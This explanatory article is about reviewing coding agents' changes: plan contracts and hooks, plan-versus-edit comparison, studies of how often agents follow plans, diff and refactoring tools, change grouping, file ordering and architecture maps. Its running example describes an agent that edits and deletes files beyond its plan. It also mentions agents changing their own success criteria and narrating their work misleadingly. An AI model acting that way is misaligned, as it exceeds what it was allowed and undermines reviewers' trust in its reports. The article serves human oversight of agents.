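Developers also wrote down what the agent should not do. One listed non-goals, such as parts of the code to leave alone. Another wrote a "change contract" that named "allowed files, expected behavior, and what it must not touch". A third defined when the task was finished: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes." Others added pseudocode, an architecture diagram or an example of the result they wanted.

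For the shop, a change contract might read:

```
Allowed files:     orders/service.py, mail/sender.py, mail/templates.py,
                   config.py, tests/test_orders.py
Expected:          the customer gets one email after a successful payment
Must not change:   payments/, returns/
Done when:         a test with a declined card sends no email
```

The second and last lines of the contract cover the misplaced email call, which a list of files would not. The third rules out the change to the retry rules. The contract does not name `notify.py`, but deleting it would also be a violation because the file is not on the allowed list.

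An agent can still ignore a contract that exists only as text. Some developers in the Reddit discussions preferred hooks, small programs that the harness runs at set moments. In OpenDev, a hook can block an action and return the reason to the agent. A hook that compared each edit with the allowed list would stop the agent from editing `payments/client.py`. Deletions are harder to catch because an agent can delete a file through a shell command, and the hook would have to work out which files that command affects.

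The Reddit discussions show what some developers do, but are weak evidence that their methods work. Park and colleagues used a language model to find discussions with many passages about supervision, so people with elaborate methods are probably overrepresented. Some developers claimed that a good plan let an agent run for days or finish in one pass, but nobody checked those claims. Park and colleagues leave open whether more effort in planning reduces later correction.

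### Comparing planned files with edited files

Once the agent has finished, software can compare the files named in the plan with the files the agent created, edited or deleted. The version control system can list the changed files. The planned files are easy to extract if the plan has sections for files to modify and files to create, as OpenDev's does.

In the shop, *P* contains five files and *A* contains six. Four files are in both: `orders/service.py`, `mail/sender.py`, `mail/templates.py` and `config.py`. This gives two proportions:

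- share of the plan that the agent touched: |*P* ∩ *A*| / |*P*| = 4/5 = 80%
- share of the edited files that were in the plan: |*P* ∩ *A*| / |*A*| = 4/6 ≈ 67%

The files that do not match are more useful than the percentages, because they show where the agent departed from the plan.

| Problem in the shop | Does the comparison flag it? |
|---|---|
| Changed retry rules in `payments/client.py` | Yes, as an unplanned edit |
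| Deleted `notify.py` | Yes, as an unplanned deletion |
| Missing test | Yes, as a planned file that the agent did not touch |
| Email sent before payment | No, because the mistake is in a planned file |
| Broken import in `returns/service.py` | No, because the file is in neither set |

The comparison gives an indirect clue to the broken import, because a developer who sees the unplanned deletion may search for code that used the file. It gives no sign of the misplaced email call and may mislead the developer, since it shows `orders/service.py` as a planned file that the agent edited as promised.

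The percentages alone are a poor summary because they can hide a serious mismatch in a large change. Suppose a plan lists 40 files, and the agent edits 38 of them plus the same two unplanned files. Both proportions are now 95%, which looks much better than the shop's result, but the unrequested change to the payment code is just as serious. An interface should therefore list the mismatched files by name, with the sensitive ones first.

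The comparison also works better when it includes the planned action, not just the path. If the plan was to edit `config.py` and the agent deleted it, comparing paths alone would count that as a match. The result means little if the plan is too broad, since no edit within the project would count as unplanned if the agent had planned to change "any file in the project".

A mismatch is not necessarily a mistake. If the agent had noticed that the returns code used `notify.py` and had updated `returns/service.py`, it would have fixed the broken import. But *A* would then contain seven files, and the share of edited files that were in the plan would fall from 67% to 57%.

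OpenDev can revise a plan during the run, which is a sensible response to discoveries like this but complicates checking the edits against the plan. If the agent adds `payments/client.py` to the plan halfway through, the final plan and the edits will match. The interface should therefore keep the plan the user approved and show later additions separately, with the agent's reason for each. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues made a related complaint, that the agent had to be kept from changing its own criteria as it went.

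### How closely agents follow plans

Some developers reviewing finished work trust that the agent followed its plan, a shortcut that would be safer if agents usually did. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three openly available models on several kinds of task, including SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. The model first wrote a plan, then worked in the usual loop with the plan in its prompt but nothing to enforce it.

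A program then matched each planned step to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as followed only if every step it could score happened in the planned order, with other actions allowed in between. On SWE-bench Verified, the three models followed their plans in 25%, 24% and 12% of runs. The rate was 33% to 48% for the shortest plans and at most 4% for plans of more than ten steps, though some of these groups contained few runs.

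One missed or misplaced step makes the whole plan count as not followed, so the agents may still have done most of what they planned. For example, an agent with a 75% chance of carrying out each step in order, independently of the others, would complete a five-step plan without a departure only 24% of the time (0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24). Some departures were probably sensible, but a reviewer who assumes that every step of a long plan happened as written will usually be wrong, at least with these models.

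Oota and colleagues also tried software that enforced the structure of the plan, for instance by making the agent execute one step at a time and then revise the remaining steps. Success on SWE-bench Verified rose from 36% to 44%. Keeping an agent to a plan may improve the code as well as make it easier to review, although some of the gain could come from revising the plan.

A larger study, *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026), analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent with four models. The agent's standard instructions were a more general plan to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, fix the code and validate the fix. The plan was the same for every task and named no files.

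The researchers scored each run by combining three measures, each with a maximum of 1:

*plan compliance* = (*coverage* × *order* × *fidelity*)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share whose first occurrence was in the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. An agent that reproduces the bug before looking for the relevant code, but otherwise follows the plan, scores 1 for coverage, 0.75 for order and 1 for fidelity, or about 0.91 overall.

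GPT-5 mini usually skipped the planned step of reproducing the bug, while Devstral-small kept to the planned order but often added other work. On average, runs that solved the problem followed the plan more closely. Removing the plan also lowered the success rate, which suggests that the plan itself helped, and that the link is not only due to agents following plans more closely on easy problems.

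Changing the plan had less predictable effects. A poor plan was worse than none, and adding sensible phases early on could also lower success if they did not fit how the model tended to work. So a user who adds steps because they are good practice may make the result worse.

Repeating the plan every five steps reduced departures from it and improved success. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can lose its influence as error messages and file contents fill the prompt. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a planning setup in which the harness stores the plan separately and supplies the current version before every request to the model. Some developers in Park and colleagues' study used tools that did much the same with their goals.

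These results come from automated tests, mostly with models smaller or older than the leading ones, so newer agents may follow plans more closely. Both studies of adherence scored steps or phases rather than files, so the shop's developer cannot learn from them how often an agent edits a file its plan did not include.

### Whether reviewing a plan is worth the time

The main argument for reviewing a plan is that corrections take little work before code exists. At 200 to 250 words a minute, an 876-word plan takes about four minutes to read, much less time than reviewing a multi-file change twice.

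This argument is somewhat weaker for agents, because they also make it easy to throw code away. Cursor's help page advises users who get the wrong result to restore the earlier files, make the plan more specific and run it again. An early correction therefore mainly saves the person from spending time reviewing the first attempt and from the risk of accepting it. That risk matters more for the misplaced email call, which a trial order can miss, than for an obvious error.

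A plan also leaves things out. One developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan could not contain everything they intended, and that the agent filled some gaps by guessing. The developer saw those guesses only when reviewing the result. A more detailed plan leaves less to guess but takes longer to write and read, and at some point the developer is specifying the code line by line.

People do not always improve a plan when they edit it. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment (2025), people used an LLM agent for everyday tasks, such as making transactions or choosing a travel itinerary.

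Involving users in planning sometimes made the plan worse, and the researchers excluded those cases from their analysis of the next stage. Involving users while the agent carried out the plan clearly improved results in only one task, where users could correct the agent when it chose the wrong itinerary.

The same experiment shows why users need to be able to edit the plan. In one task, the agent's plan put two actions into a single step, and the agent missed one of the transactions when users could not change the plan. The experiment did not involve programming. Developers may edit plans more successfully, because they know their own code better than most people know an unfamiliar assistant.

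Developers disagree about how much of the planning they should do themselves. Ververs and colleagues surveyed agent users and found that 54% thought developing and criticising ideas in a plan should fall mainly or entirely to the human, 31% preferred an equal split and 15% leaned towards the agent. But 86% thought the human should make the final judgement on whether a change is ready to ship. As an agent does more of the planning, the user's role is increasingly to approve a document that already looks finished.

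Approval can then become routine. Schram's *Plan mode* describes Untether, a tool for controlling Claude Code from a phone, which has a setting that approves every plan automatically. Developers who use it lose the chance to correct the plan early, but they can still compare the edits with the plan. None of these sources measures how often developers approve plans they have not read. In Catalan and colleagues' small study, most of the engineers read their plans carefully.

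xAI recommends plan mode for unclear requirements and far-reaching restructuring, and advises skipping it for obvious bug fixes and renames. That is reasonable for a name used in one file. But it was a rename that led Valente's agent to leave an old import behind, and a plan would have prevented that only if it had listed every file that used the old name.

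## Turning a raw diff into parts a person can read

Comparing the planned files with the edited ones shows where an agent departed from its plan, but a reviewer still has to read the edits. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically. Before the review starts, software can mark code that has only moved, separate unrelated edits and put the files in a more useful order.

### How a line diff finds the changes

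Version control systems store successive versions of a file, so a diff tool has to work out what changed between them. It looks for an edit script, a list of edits that turns the old version into the new one. *Fine-grained and Accurate Source Code Differencing* (Falleri, Morandat and colleagues, 2014) explains that the Unix `diff` tool does this with Myers's algorithm, whose only edits are adding and deleting whole lines. *A Novel Refactoring and Semantic Aware Abstract Syntax Tree Differencing Tool* (Alikhanifard and Tsantalis, 2024) reports that GitHub and the review tool Gerrit use the same algorithm.

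Many edit scripts produce the same result. A tool could, for example, delete the whole old file and add the whole new one. Myers's algorithm finds a script with the fewest edits, which is

*D* = *N* + *M* − 2*L*

where *N* and *M* are the numbers of lines in the old and new versions, and *L* is the largest number of lines that can stay in place without changing their order.

Suppose the online shop's developer notices that the confirmation email goes out too early and moves the call below the payment.

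```
Old version                           New version
1  reserve_stock(order)               1  reserve_stock(order)
2  send_confirmation(order)           2  charge = payments.charge(order)
3  charge = payments.charge(order)    3  order.mark_paid(charge)
4  order.mark_paid(charge)            4  send_confirmation(order)
```

Each version has four lines, and three of them can stay in the same order, so the number of edits is *D* = 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2. To find those two edits, the algorithm works out how far it can get through both versions with no edits, then with one, then with two. Moving past matching lines doesn't count as an edit.

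- With no edits, it passes `reserve_stock` and stops, because the next lines differ.
- With one edit, it can delete `send_confirmation` from the old version. It then passes both payment lines and reaches the end of the old version.
- With two edits, it adds `send_confirmation` at the end and has the complete new version.

The resulting diff looks like this:

```
 reserve_stock(order)
-send_confirmation(order)
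 charge = payments.charge(order)
 order.mark_paid(charge)
+send_confirmation(order)
```

When a developer moves one line, the diff shows a deletion and an addition because the diff algorithm has no "move" edit. A reviewer can easily recognize the move in a five-line diff. This is much harder when a 60-line function moves to another file, since the reviewer sees 60 deleted lines in one place and 60 added lines in another, with nothing to connect them.

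Renaming causes a similar problem. Every line that contains the old name appears as a deleted line and an added line, even if only one word is different. Some viewers reduce this clutter. *How I Review LLM-generated Code* describes using one called delta, which highlights the parts of a line that changed.

The shortest edit script can also mislead. Code often contains many identical lines, such as `return` or a closing bracket, and a diff tool may treat one as unchanged even though it belonged to a different part of the old file.

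### Comparing syntax trees

A parser can turn source code into an abstract syntax tree (AST), in which each node represents an element of the program, such as a function, a condition or a name. GumTree, a tool from Falleri and colleagues, compares the trees of two versions of a file instead of their lines, and lists the nodes that were added, deleted, moved or updated.

Once a script can include moves, finding the shortest one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast for all large inputs. GumTree therefore uses rules of thumb based on how developers compare files by eye:

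1. It starts at the top of both trees and pairs the largest identical pieces. It skips the smallest pieces, because otherwise a common variable name would match all over the file.
2. It then works upwards from the bottom and pairs larger nodes, such as functions, if enough of their contents already match.
3. Inside each of these pairs, it searches the remaining nodes for further matches with a slower, exact method, provided that there are few enough of them.
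4. Finally, it derives the edit script from all the pairs.

For step 2, GumTree calculates how much two nodes have in common:

*similarity* = 2*m* / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of nodes below each of the two nodes being compared, and *m* is the number of pairs already matched among them. Falleri and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.5. If a function had 20 nodes before the change and 30 after it, and 18 of them match, the similarity is 2 × 18 / (20 + 30) = 0.72, so GumTree treats it as the same function.

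The GumTree paper's example is a small Java function that returns "Foo!" when its input is 0. In the new version, it returns "Bar" for 0 and "Foo!" for −1, and the function has changed from public to private. A line diff would show most of the function as replaced. Of the nine actions in GumTree's script, seven add the nodes for the new result and the new condition, one moves the old `return` statement under that condition, and one changes `public` to `private`. The script describes the change more accurately than the line diff, but a list of nine such actions would be tedious to read, so a viewer has to display them as highlights in the code.

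Alikhanifard and Tsantalis collected cases in which GumTree and similar tools match the wrong code. One cause is that each node can belong to only one pair. In one project, a developer replaced two copies of the same code with a call to a new function. GumTree correctly matched one copy with the new function but matched the other with unrelated new code.

Another cause is that GumTree compares one pair of files at a time. In a second project, developers had moved several methods (functions that belong to a class) between files. GumTree matched two methods moved out of a file with two moved into it, so they appeared to have been renamed. A reviewer could waste a lot of time looking for the reason for these apparent renames.

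Alikhanifard and Tsantalis also cite tests by other researchers in which GumTree produced inaccurate matches in 20% to 29% of file revisions. One competing tool did so in 21% to 30% of revisions, and another in 25% to 36%. These are percentages of revisions, not of individual matches, so most matches in an affected file may still be right.

*BDiff* (2025) reports that, in evaluations, GumTree's output was often easier to understand than that of Unix `diff`. This does not establish that reviewers find more defects with it. In the shop, a tree diff would show the misplaced email call as an added statement, which is no more informative than the line diff. It would help more with the developer's correction, which it would show as a single move.

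### Recognising refactorings

Refactoring means reorganising code without intending to change what it does, for instance by renaming a function or moving it to another file. RefactoringMiner detects refactorings in Java. Its input is two versions of a whole set of files, so it can follow code from one file to another. Version 3.0, which Alikhanifard and Tsantalis describe, finds matches in four phases:

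1. It pairs the classes, methods and fields that have kept the same signature, which for a method is its name and the types of its inputs.
2. Within the paired classes, it compares the remaining methods statement by statement to find those with a new name or different inputs.
3. It pairs the remaining classes by the methods and fields they share, to find classes that developers renamed or moved.
4. It compares the methods left over from all classes, to find those that moved to another file.

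To match two statements that differ, RefactoringMiner tries replacing parts of one with parts of the other, such as an old name with a new one, and accepts the match only if the two become identical. It doesn't use a similarity score for this. It outputs a list of refactorings and a diff of the entire change. Moved methods have a purple border in the diff, and pointing at one shows where it came from or went.

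To test RefactoringMiner, Alikhanifard and Tsantalis built a benchmark of 800 bug fixes and 188 refactoring changes and checked the correct matches by hand. They report that it was considerably more accurate than the other tools, especially on the refactorings. But they created both the tool and the benchmark, and they included only refactoring changes that affected one or two files, so the results are weak evidence of how well it handles the larger changes that agents can make.

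RAID (Brito and Valente, 2021) is a browser extension that adds an "R" button to GitHub's diff wherever it detects a refactoring. Clicking the button on a moved function opens the old and new versions side by side, with only the remaining differences highlighted. Eight developers at a music-software company used RAID for three months, and 84 of their 325 pull requests contained refactorings.

| Refactoring | Cases | Median lines to review in GitHub's diff | Median lines to review in RAID |
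|---|---|---|---|
| Moved function | 32 | 14.5 | 2 |
| Part of a function turned into a new function | 44 | 113 | 55 |

In 23 of the 32 moves, the function went to another file, the case in which an ordinary diff is least helpful. All eight developers considered RAID an improvement. But the study had no comparison group, and a shorter diff is only an indirect sign of less work. Brito and Valente acknowledge that measuring the effort saved would take a controlled experiment.

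Showing fewer lines also makes detection errors more serious, because the reviewer relies on the software to hide the right ones. RAID's detector finds about 80% of the refactorings in Go code, and about 92% of those it reports are real. When Brito and Valente checked the moves and extractions in their study, 10 (13.2%) were false positives.

Even a correctly detected move can break code. Suppose the shop's agent had moved a function from `notify.py` to `mail/sender.py` without altering it. A refactoring-aware diff would show almost no changed lines, and a reviewer might reasonably pass over it, but `returns/service.py` would still import the function from its old location.

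### Splitting a change into groups

Some changes are hard to read because they combine several tasks. Tao and Kim, in *Partitioning composite code changes to facilitate code review*, inspected 453 changes to open-source projects and found that up to 29% did this. The shop's agent also combined tasks when it edited the payment code while adding an email feature.

One way to split a change is to group edits that refer to one another. The software links two hunks if one defines something the other uses, such as a function or a setting. Hunks that are linked, directly or through other hunks, go in the same group. A hunk with no links forms its own group.

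In the shop, the new line in `orders/service.py` calls `send_confirmation`, which `mail/sender.py` defines. That file uses a template from `mail/templates.py` and a setting from `config.py`. The other two edits have no such links.

| Group | Files | Links between the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Email feature | `orders/service.py`, `mail/sender.py`, `mail/templates.py`, `config.py` | A function call, a template and a setting |
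| Payments edit | `payments/client.py` | None |
| Deletion | `notify.py` | None |

Without using the plan, the split separates what the developer asked for from two changes nobody asked for. The developer can now accept the email feature, once it works, and reject the change to the retry rules. In an ordinary file list, all six files look like parts of the same job.

*Helping developers help themselves* (2015), by Barnett, Bird and colleagues, presented Microsoft's ClusterChanges, an early tool for dividing a diff into parts. According to *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021), the tool finds definitions and their uses in C# code and sorts the edited regions into trivial and non-trivial groups. Barnett and colleagues evaluated it with a quantitative analysis and a user study. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) lists their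 data as interviews and 1,000 changes from private projects.

According to a blog summary of *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015), developers found the groups helpful in reviews. People wrote all the changes in the study, years before coding agents existed. An agent may stray from its task differently from how a person mixes two bug fixes, so the study does not show how well the method separates an agent's unrequested edits.

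*The effects of change decomposition on code review* (Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) reports a controlled experiment that compared reviews of large changes with reviews of the same kind of work split into parts. The clearest gain from splitting was that reviewers raised fewer false alarms. They also looked at more of the surrounding code, but they did not find more defects or understand the purpose of the change better. The experiment had only 28 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

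Tools can also link edits using more than definitions and uses. *Untangling Fine-Grained Code Changes* (2015) describes software that estimates whether two edits belong together from clues such as whether they are in the same class, how close in time the developer made them, and whether both were made between the same two test runs. The software then merges the most similar edits step by step until it reaches a chosen similarity threshold. A stricter threshold leaves a larger number of smaller groups.

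The times of an agent's edits and test runs are easy to get from its log. They may be less useful for splitting up an agent's diff than a person's, because an agent can edit two unrelated files within seconds.

Since any method will sometimes group edits wrongly, reviewers need a way to correct the result. *ChangeBeadsThreader* (2020) lets them do this by hand. In one example, it grouped two fixes to a function with a line added for debugging. The user noticed that the line had a different purpose, selected it and split it into a new group.

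### Why a group may not work on its own

The software finds these groups by looking for links between edits, without running any code. A group is therefore not necessarily a chunk, which is the smallest group of edits that can be applied together without breaking the build or the tests.

Suppose the agent had deleted `notify.py` and removed its name from a text file that lists the modules to load at startup. Software that only follows definitions and uses in program code would miss this connection and put the two edits in separate groups. If the developer accepted the deletion but rejected the edit to the text file, the shop would fail to start.

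A group can also be larger than a chunk. The developer could add `mail/templates.py` on its own without breaking anything, because nothing would use it yet.

A tool can check whether a group works alone by applying it to the old version of the code and running the build and the tests. The deletion of `notify.py` would still pass, because none of the shop's tests processes a return.

### Whether file order affects what reviewers find

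Baum and colleagues found that developers tend to start a review with the first file on the screen. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) began with 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub and found that files near the top of the list received more comments than files near the bottom. The correlation was weak (−0.20), but position still mattered after accounting for the number of changed lines, the number of people commenting and whether the file was a test.

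They then ran an experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Everyone reviewed the same change to five short Java files, without knowing that the first and last files each contained a defect. For about half of the participants, the researchers swapped these two files by renaming them, so that the alphabetical list still looked normal.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
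|---|---|---|
| Customers at one membership level did not get their discount | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing `break` made shipping to the UK too expensive | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the discount defect (the number of people who found it divided by the number who missed it) were 64% lower when its file came last. The difference for the shipping defect was smaller and could easily be due to chance. So a file's position can greatly affect whether people find a defect, but the experiment does not show that it does so for every defect.

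Participants had the first file on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes. Fregnan and colleagues suggest that attention may fade during a review, or that reviewers may run short of working memory. Most participants did not think the position of a defect had affected them. Reviewers who are unaware of the effect are unlikely to correct for it, which is a good reason for the tool to do so.

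*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) looked for the same effect in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. It counted a file as having a missed bug if a bug fix changed it in the next pull request that touched it. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in 30th.

The effect is very small, and the measure behind it is crude. It identifies bug fixes from words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages, and classes more than half of the files as having a missed bug. The rate was also 35.1% for pull requests with ten files, compared with over 60% for those with two or three, a difference that reading order cannot explain. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is much better evidence that order affects what people find.

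Rahman and colleagues found that with each additional file in a pull request, the odds that a given file would receive any comment fell by about 8.7%. If that effect is constant, going from five files to 15 lowers the odds by about 60%. Splitting a large change might therefore give each file more attention, as long as the reviewer does not rush through the parts.

### Choosing a better order

In an earlier survey by the same researchers, only 10.2% of 1,355 developers considered alphabetical order best for multi-file changes. Rahman and colleagues cite a study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the displayed alphabetical order, often starting with the largest edits, the tests or the files most closely related to the description. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) searched GitHub reviews for signs of such alternatives, including "largest diff first" and "most similar first".

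An edit's size is a poor guide to its importance, though putting the largest edits first is easy to automate. In the shop, the new email template is probably the longest file, while the misplaced call is a single line.

The case for keeping related files together is stronger. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which people with greater working memory were better at finding defects that depend on code in several places. For other defects, the link with working memory was weak. A reviewer who reads a function straight after the line that calls it has less to remember. Rahman and colleagues note that Gonçalves and colleagues also recommend grouping related changes. These findings support grouping, but they do not measure how many more defects people find when a tool does it.

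In alphabetical order, the shop's list is:

1. `config.py`
2. `mail/sender.py`
3. `mail/templates.py`
4. `notify.py`
5. `orders/service.py`
6. `payments/client.py`

The reviewer reads how the email works before seeing when the shop sends it, and the unrequested change to the payment code comes last. A better order would start with `payments/client.py` and the deletion of `notify.py`, because the reviewer needs to decide whether they belong in the change. The reviewer would then read `orders/service.py` and then the email code it calls.

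Some files must come last in any order, so choosing an order means deciding which code needs the least attention. The settings and the email template are reasonable candidates here. An interface could also let reviewers resume where they stopped after a break, instead of always opening at the top.

### How current tools present agents' changes

Developers can divide a large change into stacked pull requests, in which each pull request builds on the one below it. The shop's email feature could become a stack of three:

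1. Add the settings and the email template.
2. Add the code that sends the email.
3. Call that code when a customer places an order, and add the missing test.

Each diff contains only its own step, and the automatic tests run on that step together with the ones below it. Every step has to work once the earlier ones are in place, which is a stricter requirement than for groups linked by definitions and uses. The payments edit and the deletion do not belong in this stack, so they would need separate pull requests with their own justification.

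The diff for the third step would be very short, with `send_confirmation` directly above the unchanged `payments.charge` line, so the reviewer would have a good chance of noticing the mistake. But correcting the first step may require changes to the other two, and someone who reviews the steps days apart may forget how they fit together.

*How I Review LLM-generated Code* recommends a related approach, merging small changes into the main version of the code early and hiding unfinished features behind a switch. The shop could include the email code for a week without sending any emails. Reviewers would get small diffs but would still need to review the line that turns the feature on.

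Other tools leave the pull request whole and reorganise only the view. *AI can write more code than teams can review* (Gill, 2026), an article on the website of the code-review software vendor CodeRabbit, describes a view called Change Stack, which groups code by behaviour. In Gill's example, a pull request with 45 changed files becomes six reading paths. One path connects ten files that together handle signing in and includes a diagram of how a request passes between them. The reviewer can go from the diagram to the individual functions and lines.

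Gill calls the six paths a proposal that reviewers should be able to challenge, and he insists that the original diff remain available. That is sensible, because a behaviour such as signing in has no exact boundary in the code. His example shows what the view looks like, but he does not explain how the software chooses the paths or report any measurements of whether people review better with them.

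Linear's guided review presents a change as a sequence of parts. Pekala first scrolls through the whole diff to judge its size, then follows the parts, which he says "read like a story". Agents now do most of the checking for bugs, so he no longer reads line by line and spends the time judging whether the change solves the right problem. His account explains why someone might like a guided review, but he works for Linear, which sells the tool.

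A story can also make a change seem more coherent than it is. A tour of the shop's change might introduce the email feature, follow it through four files and mention the payment code at the end as a reliability improvement. A language model writing that tour can make the same kinds of mistakes that agents make when they report on or describe their own work. A safer tour would give the payments edit its own stop and state plainly that neither the request nor the plan mentioned it.

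### What remains hidden

Line diffs, tree diffs, refactoring detectors and grouping tools start from the files that changed, so none would lead the shop's developer to the broken import in `returns/service.py`. *How I Review LLM-generated Code* gives this as a reason not to trust diffs of agents' work: "A diff doesn't show the places that the LLM failed to update". Its author therefore opens the changed code in an editor, where he can read whole files and follow the logic between functions.

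Grouping can also hide a problem by separating edits that affect each other. For example, if the new rules in `payments/client.py` allow only one attempt where the old ones allowed three, more payments will fail, and those customers will already have received a confirmation email. A reviewer who reads only the payments group might see a small loss of convenience, while one who reads only the email group might assume that payments rarely fail.

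The two groups meet at `payments.charge(order)`, a line the agent did not change. Software could also connect edits through unchanged lines, but following enough of those lines connects most parts of a program, so the shop's three groups might merge back into one. A more useful compromise would be to keep the groups separate and show the reviewer where they meet.

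## Building a structure map of a codebase

A structure map shows the parts of a codebase as nodes and the dependencies between them as edges. It starts from the whole codebase, so unlike a diff, it can include unchanged files that a change affects. In the online shop, a map could show that `returns/service.py` depends on the deleted `notify.py`, if the software drawing the map finds that dependency.

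### Finding the parts and their dependencies

The nodes can be files, classes, modules or services (programs that run separately and exchange messages). Files are the easiest to find, but a map of 2,000 files is too large to read, so software usually has to combine them into larger parts.

It then looks for edges of three main kinds:

- An import edge means that one file loads another. A parser finds the import statements and matches each name to a file in the project.
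- A call edge means that one function calls another. The software has to work out which function each call refers to, as an editor does when a programmer jumps from a name to its definition.
- A data-flow edge connects code that produces a value with code that uses it. The value may pass through a database table, with no import or call between the two parts.

The shop's returns code contains an import edge:

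```
def accept_return(order):
    from notify import send_message
    refund(order)
    send_message(order.customer, "We have received your return")
```

A parser can read this import without running anything, so it can find a dependency that the shop's tests never exercise.

Once the agent has deleted `notify.py`, the edge has no file to point to. If the software drops edges it can't match, the broken import disappears from the map and the shop's code looks simpler than before. If it assumes that every unmatched name is an outside library, it shows `notify` as one. It would be better for the software to check the project's declared libraries and, if `notify` isn't among them, draw the edge to a node labelled "missing".

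The next step is grouping. According to *The Code of Theseus* (2026), the most widely used methods treat files, classes and functions as a graph and group the closely related ones. A simple measure of the connection from group *A* to group *B* is

*w*(*A*, *B*) = the number of dependencies from a file in *A* to a file in *B*

Software that groups modules looks for groups with many dependencies inside them and few between them. *The Code of Theseus* describes one approach that also draws on the project's history and the database tables that modules use. In the shop, the folders already suggest Orders, Payments, Mail and Returns. `config.py` is harder to place. If the software put it in Mail, every part that reads a setting would appear to depend on Mail.

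Finally, the groups need names, and every node needs a position on the screen.

### What static analysis misses

Static analysis examines code without running it, so it can miss dependencies that the program works out as it runs. Suppose the returns code took the module's name from a setting:

```
notifier = importlib.import_module(config.NOTIFIER)
```

The word `notify` no longer appears in `returns/service.py`, and a parser finds no import of it. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) gives a similar Java example. The analysis tool OPAL misses a call because the program stores a class name in a variable, and OPAL gives no warning that anything is missing.

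Researchers can measure such gaps by running programs and recording the calls. *DyPyBench* (2024) did this for 39 Python projects and found that 51% of the recorded calls between functions were missing from the static call graphs. But *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026) notes that most of the missing calls were on Python's built-in types, such as lists. These calls would rarely matter on a map of a project's own parts.

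Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tested two command-line programs. In asciinema, the analysis tool Joern found a route from the program's starting points to only 11 of 134 functions, yet 113 of the other 123 ran. Adding four of the missing edges would have made 50 of those 113 reachable. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 supposedly unreachable functions ran. Most of the missing edges there came from one place, where the program creates an object from each search-engine class in a list.

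These programs were chosen partly because two existing call graphs disagreed about them, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for Python programs in general. Java tools may do better. In earlier work that the paper cites, static analysis found a median of 88% of the observed calls in 31 Java programs.

A map of larger parts also tolerates more missed calls than a list of reachable functions, because detecting one dependency between two parts is enough to draw the edge. If an analysis missed half of all calls at random, an edge based on four calls would be lost only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06). But calls between the same two parts often follow the same pattern, so a tool that misses one may miss them all.

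A map could at least warn readers where edges may be missing. CGRizz, a system by Rafieian and colleagues, adds such warnings to three Java analysis tools. In programs not used to develop the warnings, they flagged 74% to 92% of the gaps.

### Three sources for a map

The first source is static analysis alone. It needs no LLM and should always give the same edges for the same version of the code. But its groups usually follow the folders or a clustering method, and neither provides a description of what a group is for.

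Adding an LLM can make the groups easier to understand. CodeBoarding, an open-source mapping tool, extracts modules and relationships with static analysis, then uses what its co-creator Milev calls "a small LLM layer to name the clusters" in *Mind-map of your codebase to see what your agent builds*. The tool's package page describes a larger role for the LLM, building "layered abstractions". A user should therefore check which files are in each group as well as whether its name fits. A group called "Order completion" that combined the mail and payment code would hide that the shop's agent had edited payments.

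The third source is an LLM that writes the whole map. GitHub Next's *Project Copernicus*, an early prototype, has an LLM summarise each file and then arrange the summaries in a three-level tree. *CIAO* (De Luca, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) combines a repository's code into one text file and sends it to GPT-5, which writes an architecture document with diagrams. The coding agent can also write the map itself, as in *Rasoi* (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

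| Source | Cost | Typical errors | How a user can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis alone | Computing time and a parser for each language | Missed dynamic calls and unhelpful groups | Run the program and compare the calls it makes with the edges |
| Static analysis and an LLM | The same, plus a fee for each LLM run | The same missed calls, plus misleading groups or names | Open each group's list of files |
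| LLM or coding agent alone | An LLM fee that tends to grow with the codebase | Invented or omitted parts and edges | Trace every edge to a line of code, then look for files that no node includes |

The LLM fees can be low. De Luca and colleagues' documents for 22 repositories, ranging from 81 to 238,951 lines, took an average of about three minutes and $1.19 each. By default, CodeBoarding's pull request tool still draws its map when a pull request opens instead of after every commit, to save on LLM runs, so the map can be out of date by the time somebody reviews the final version.

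Checking an LLM-written map is likely to take longer than drawing it. If a map has 60 edges and each takes 30 seconds to trace, the user needs half an hour to check them all, and that still doesn't cover the edges the LLM left out.

### How accurate LLM-written diagrams are

De Luca and colleagues asked 22 developers to review a generated document about a project they had worked on. Nineteen agreed that the section on components matched the code, but errors in diagrams were the most common complaint, with 32 mentions. One developer found classes missing from a class diagram, and another found arrows that should not have been there. The study measured participants' opinions, and 20 of the 22 were researchers or PhD students. Even people who know a project well enough to spot a wrong arrow may overlook a missing one.

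Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan (2026), in *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation*, reached a much harsher verdict. They generated 4,137 diagrams for 340 open-source projects that already had a diagram. For a sample of 22 projects, two people compared the new diagrams with the existing ones, without knowing which method had produced each new one. They judged that 90.9% of Claude Code's diagrams failed on accuracy, mostly because they showed too many small pieces of code instead of the main parts. ArchView, a set of agents that Sathvika and colleagues built for the task, failed 40.9% of the time.

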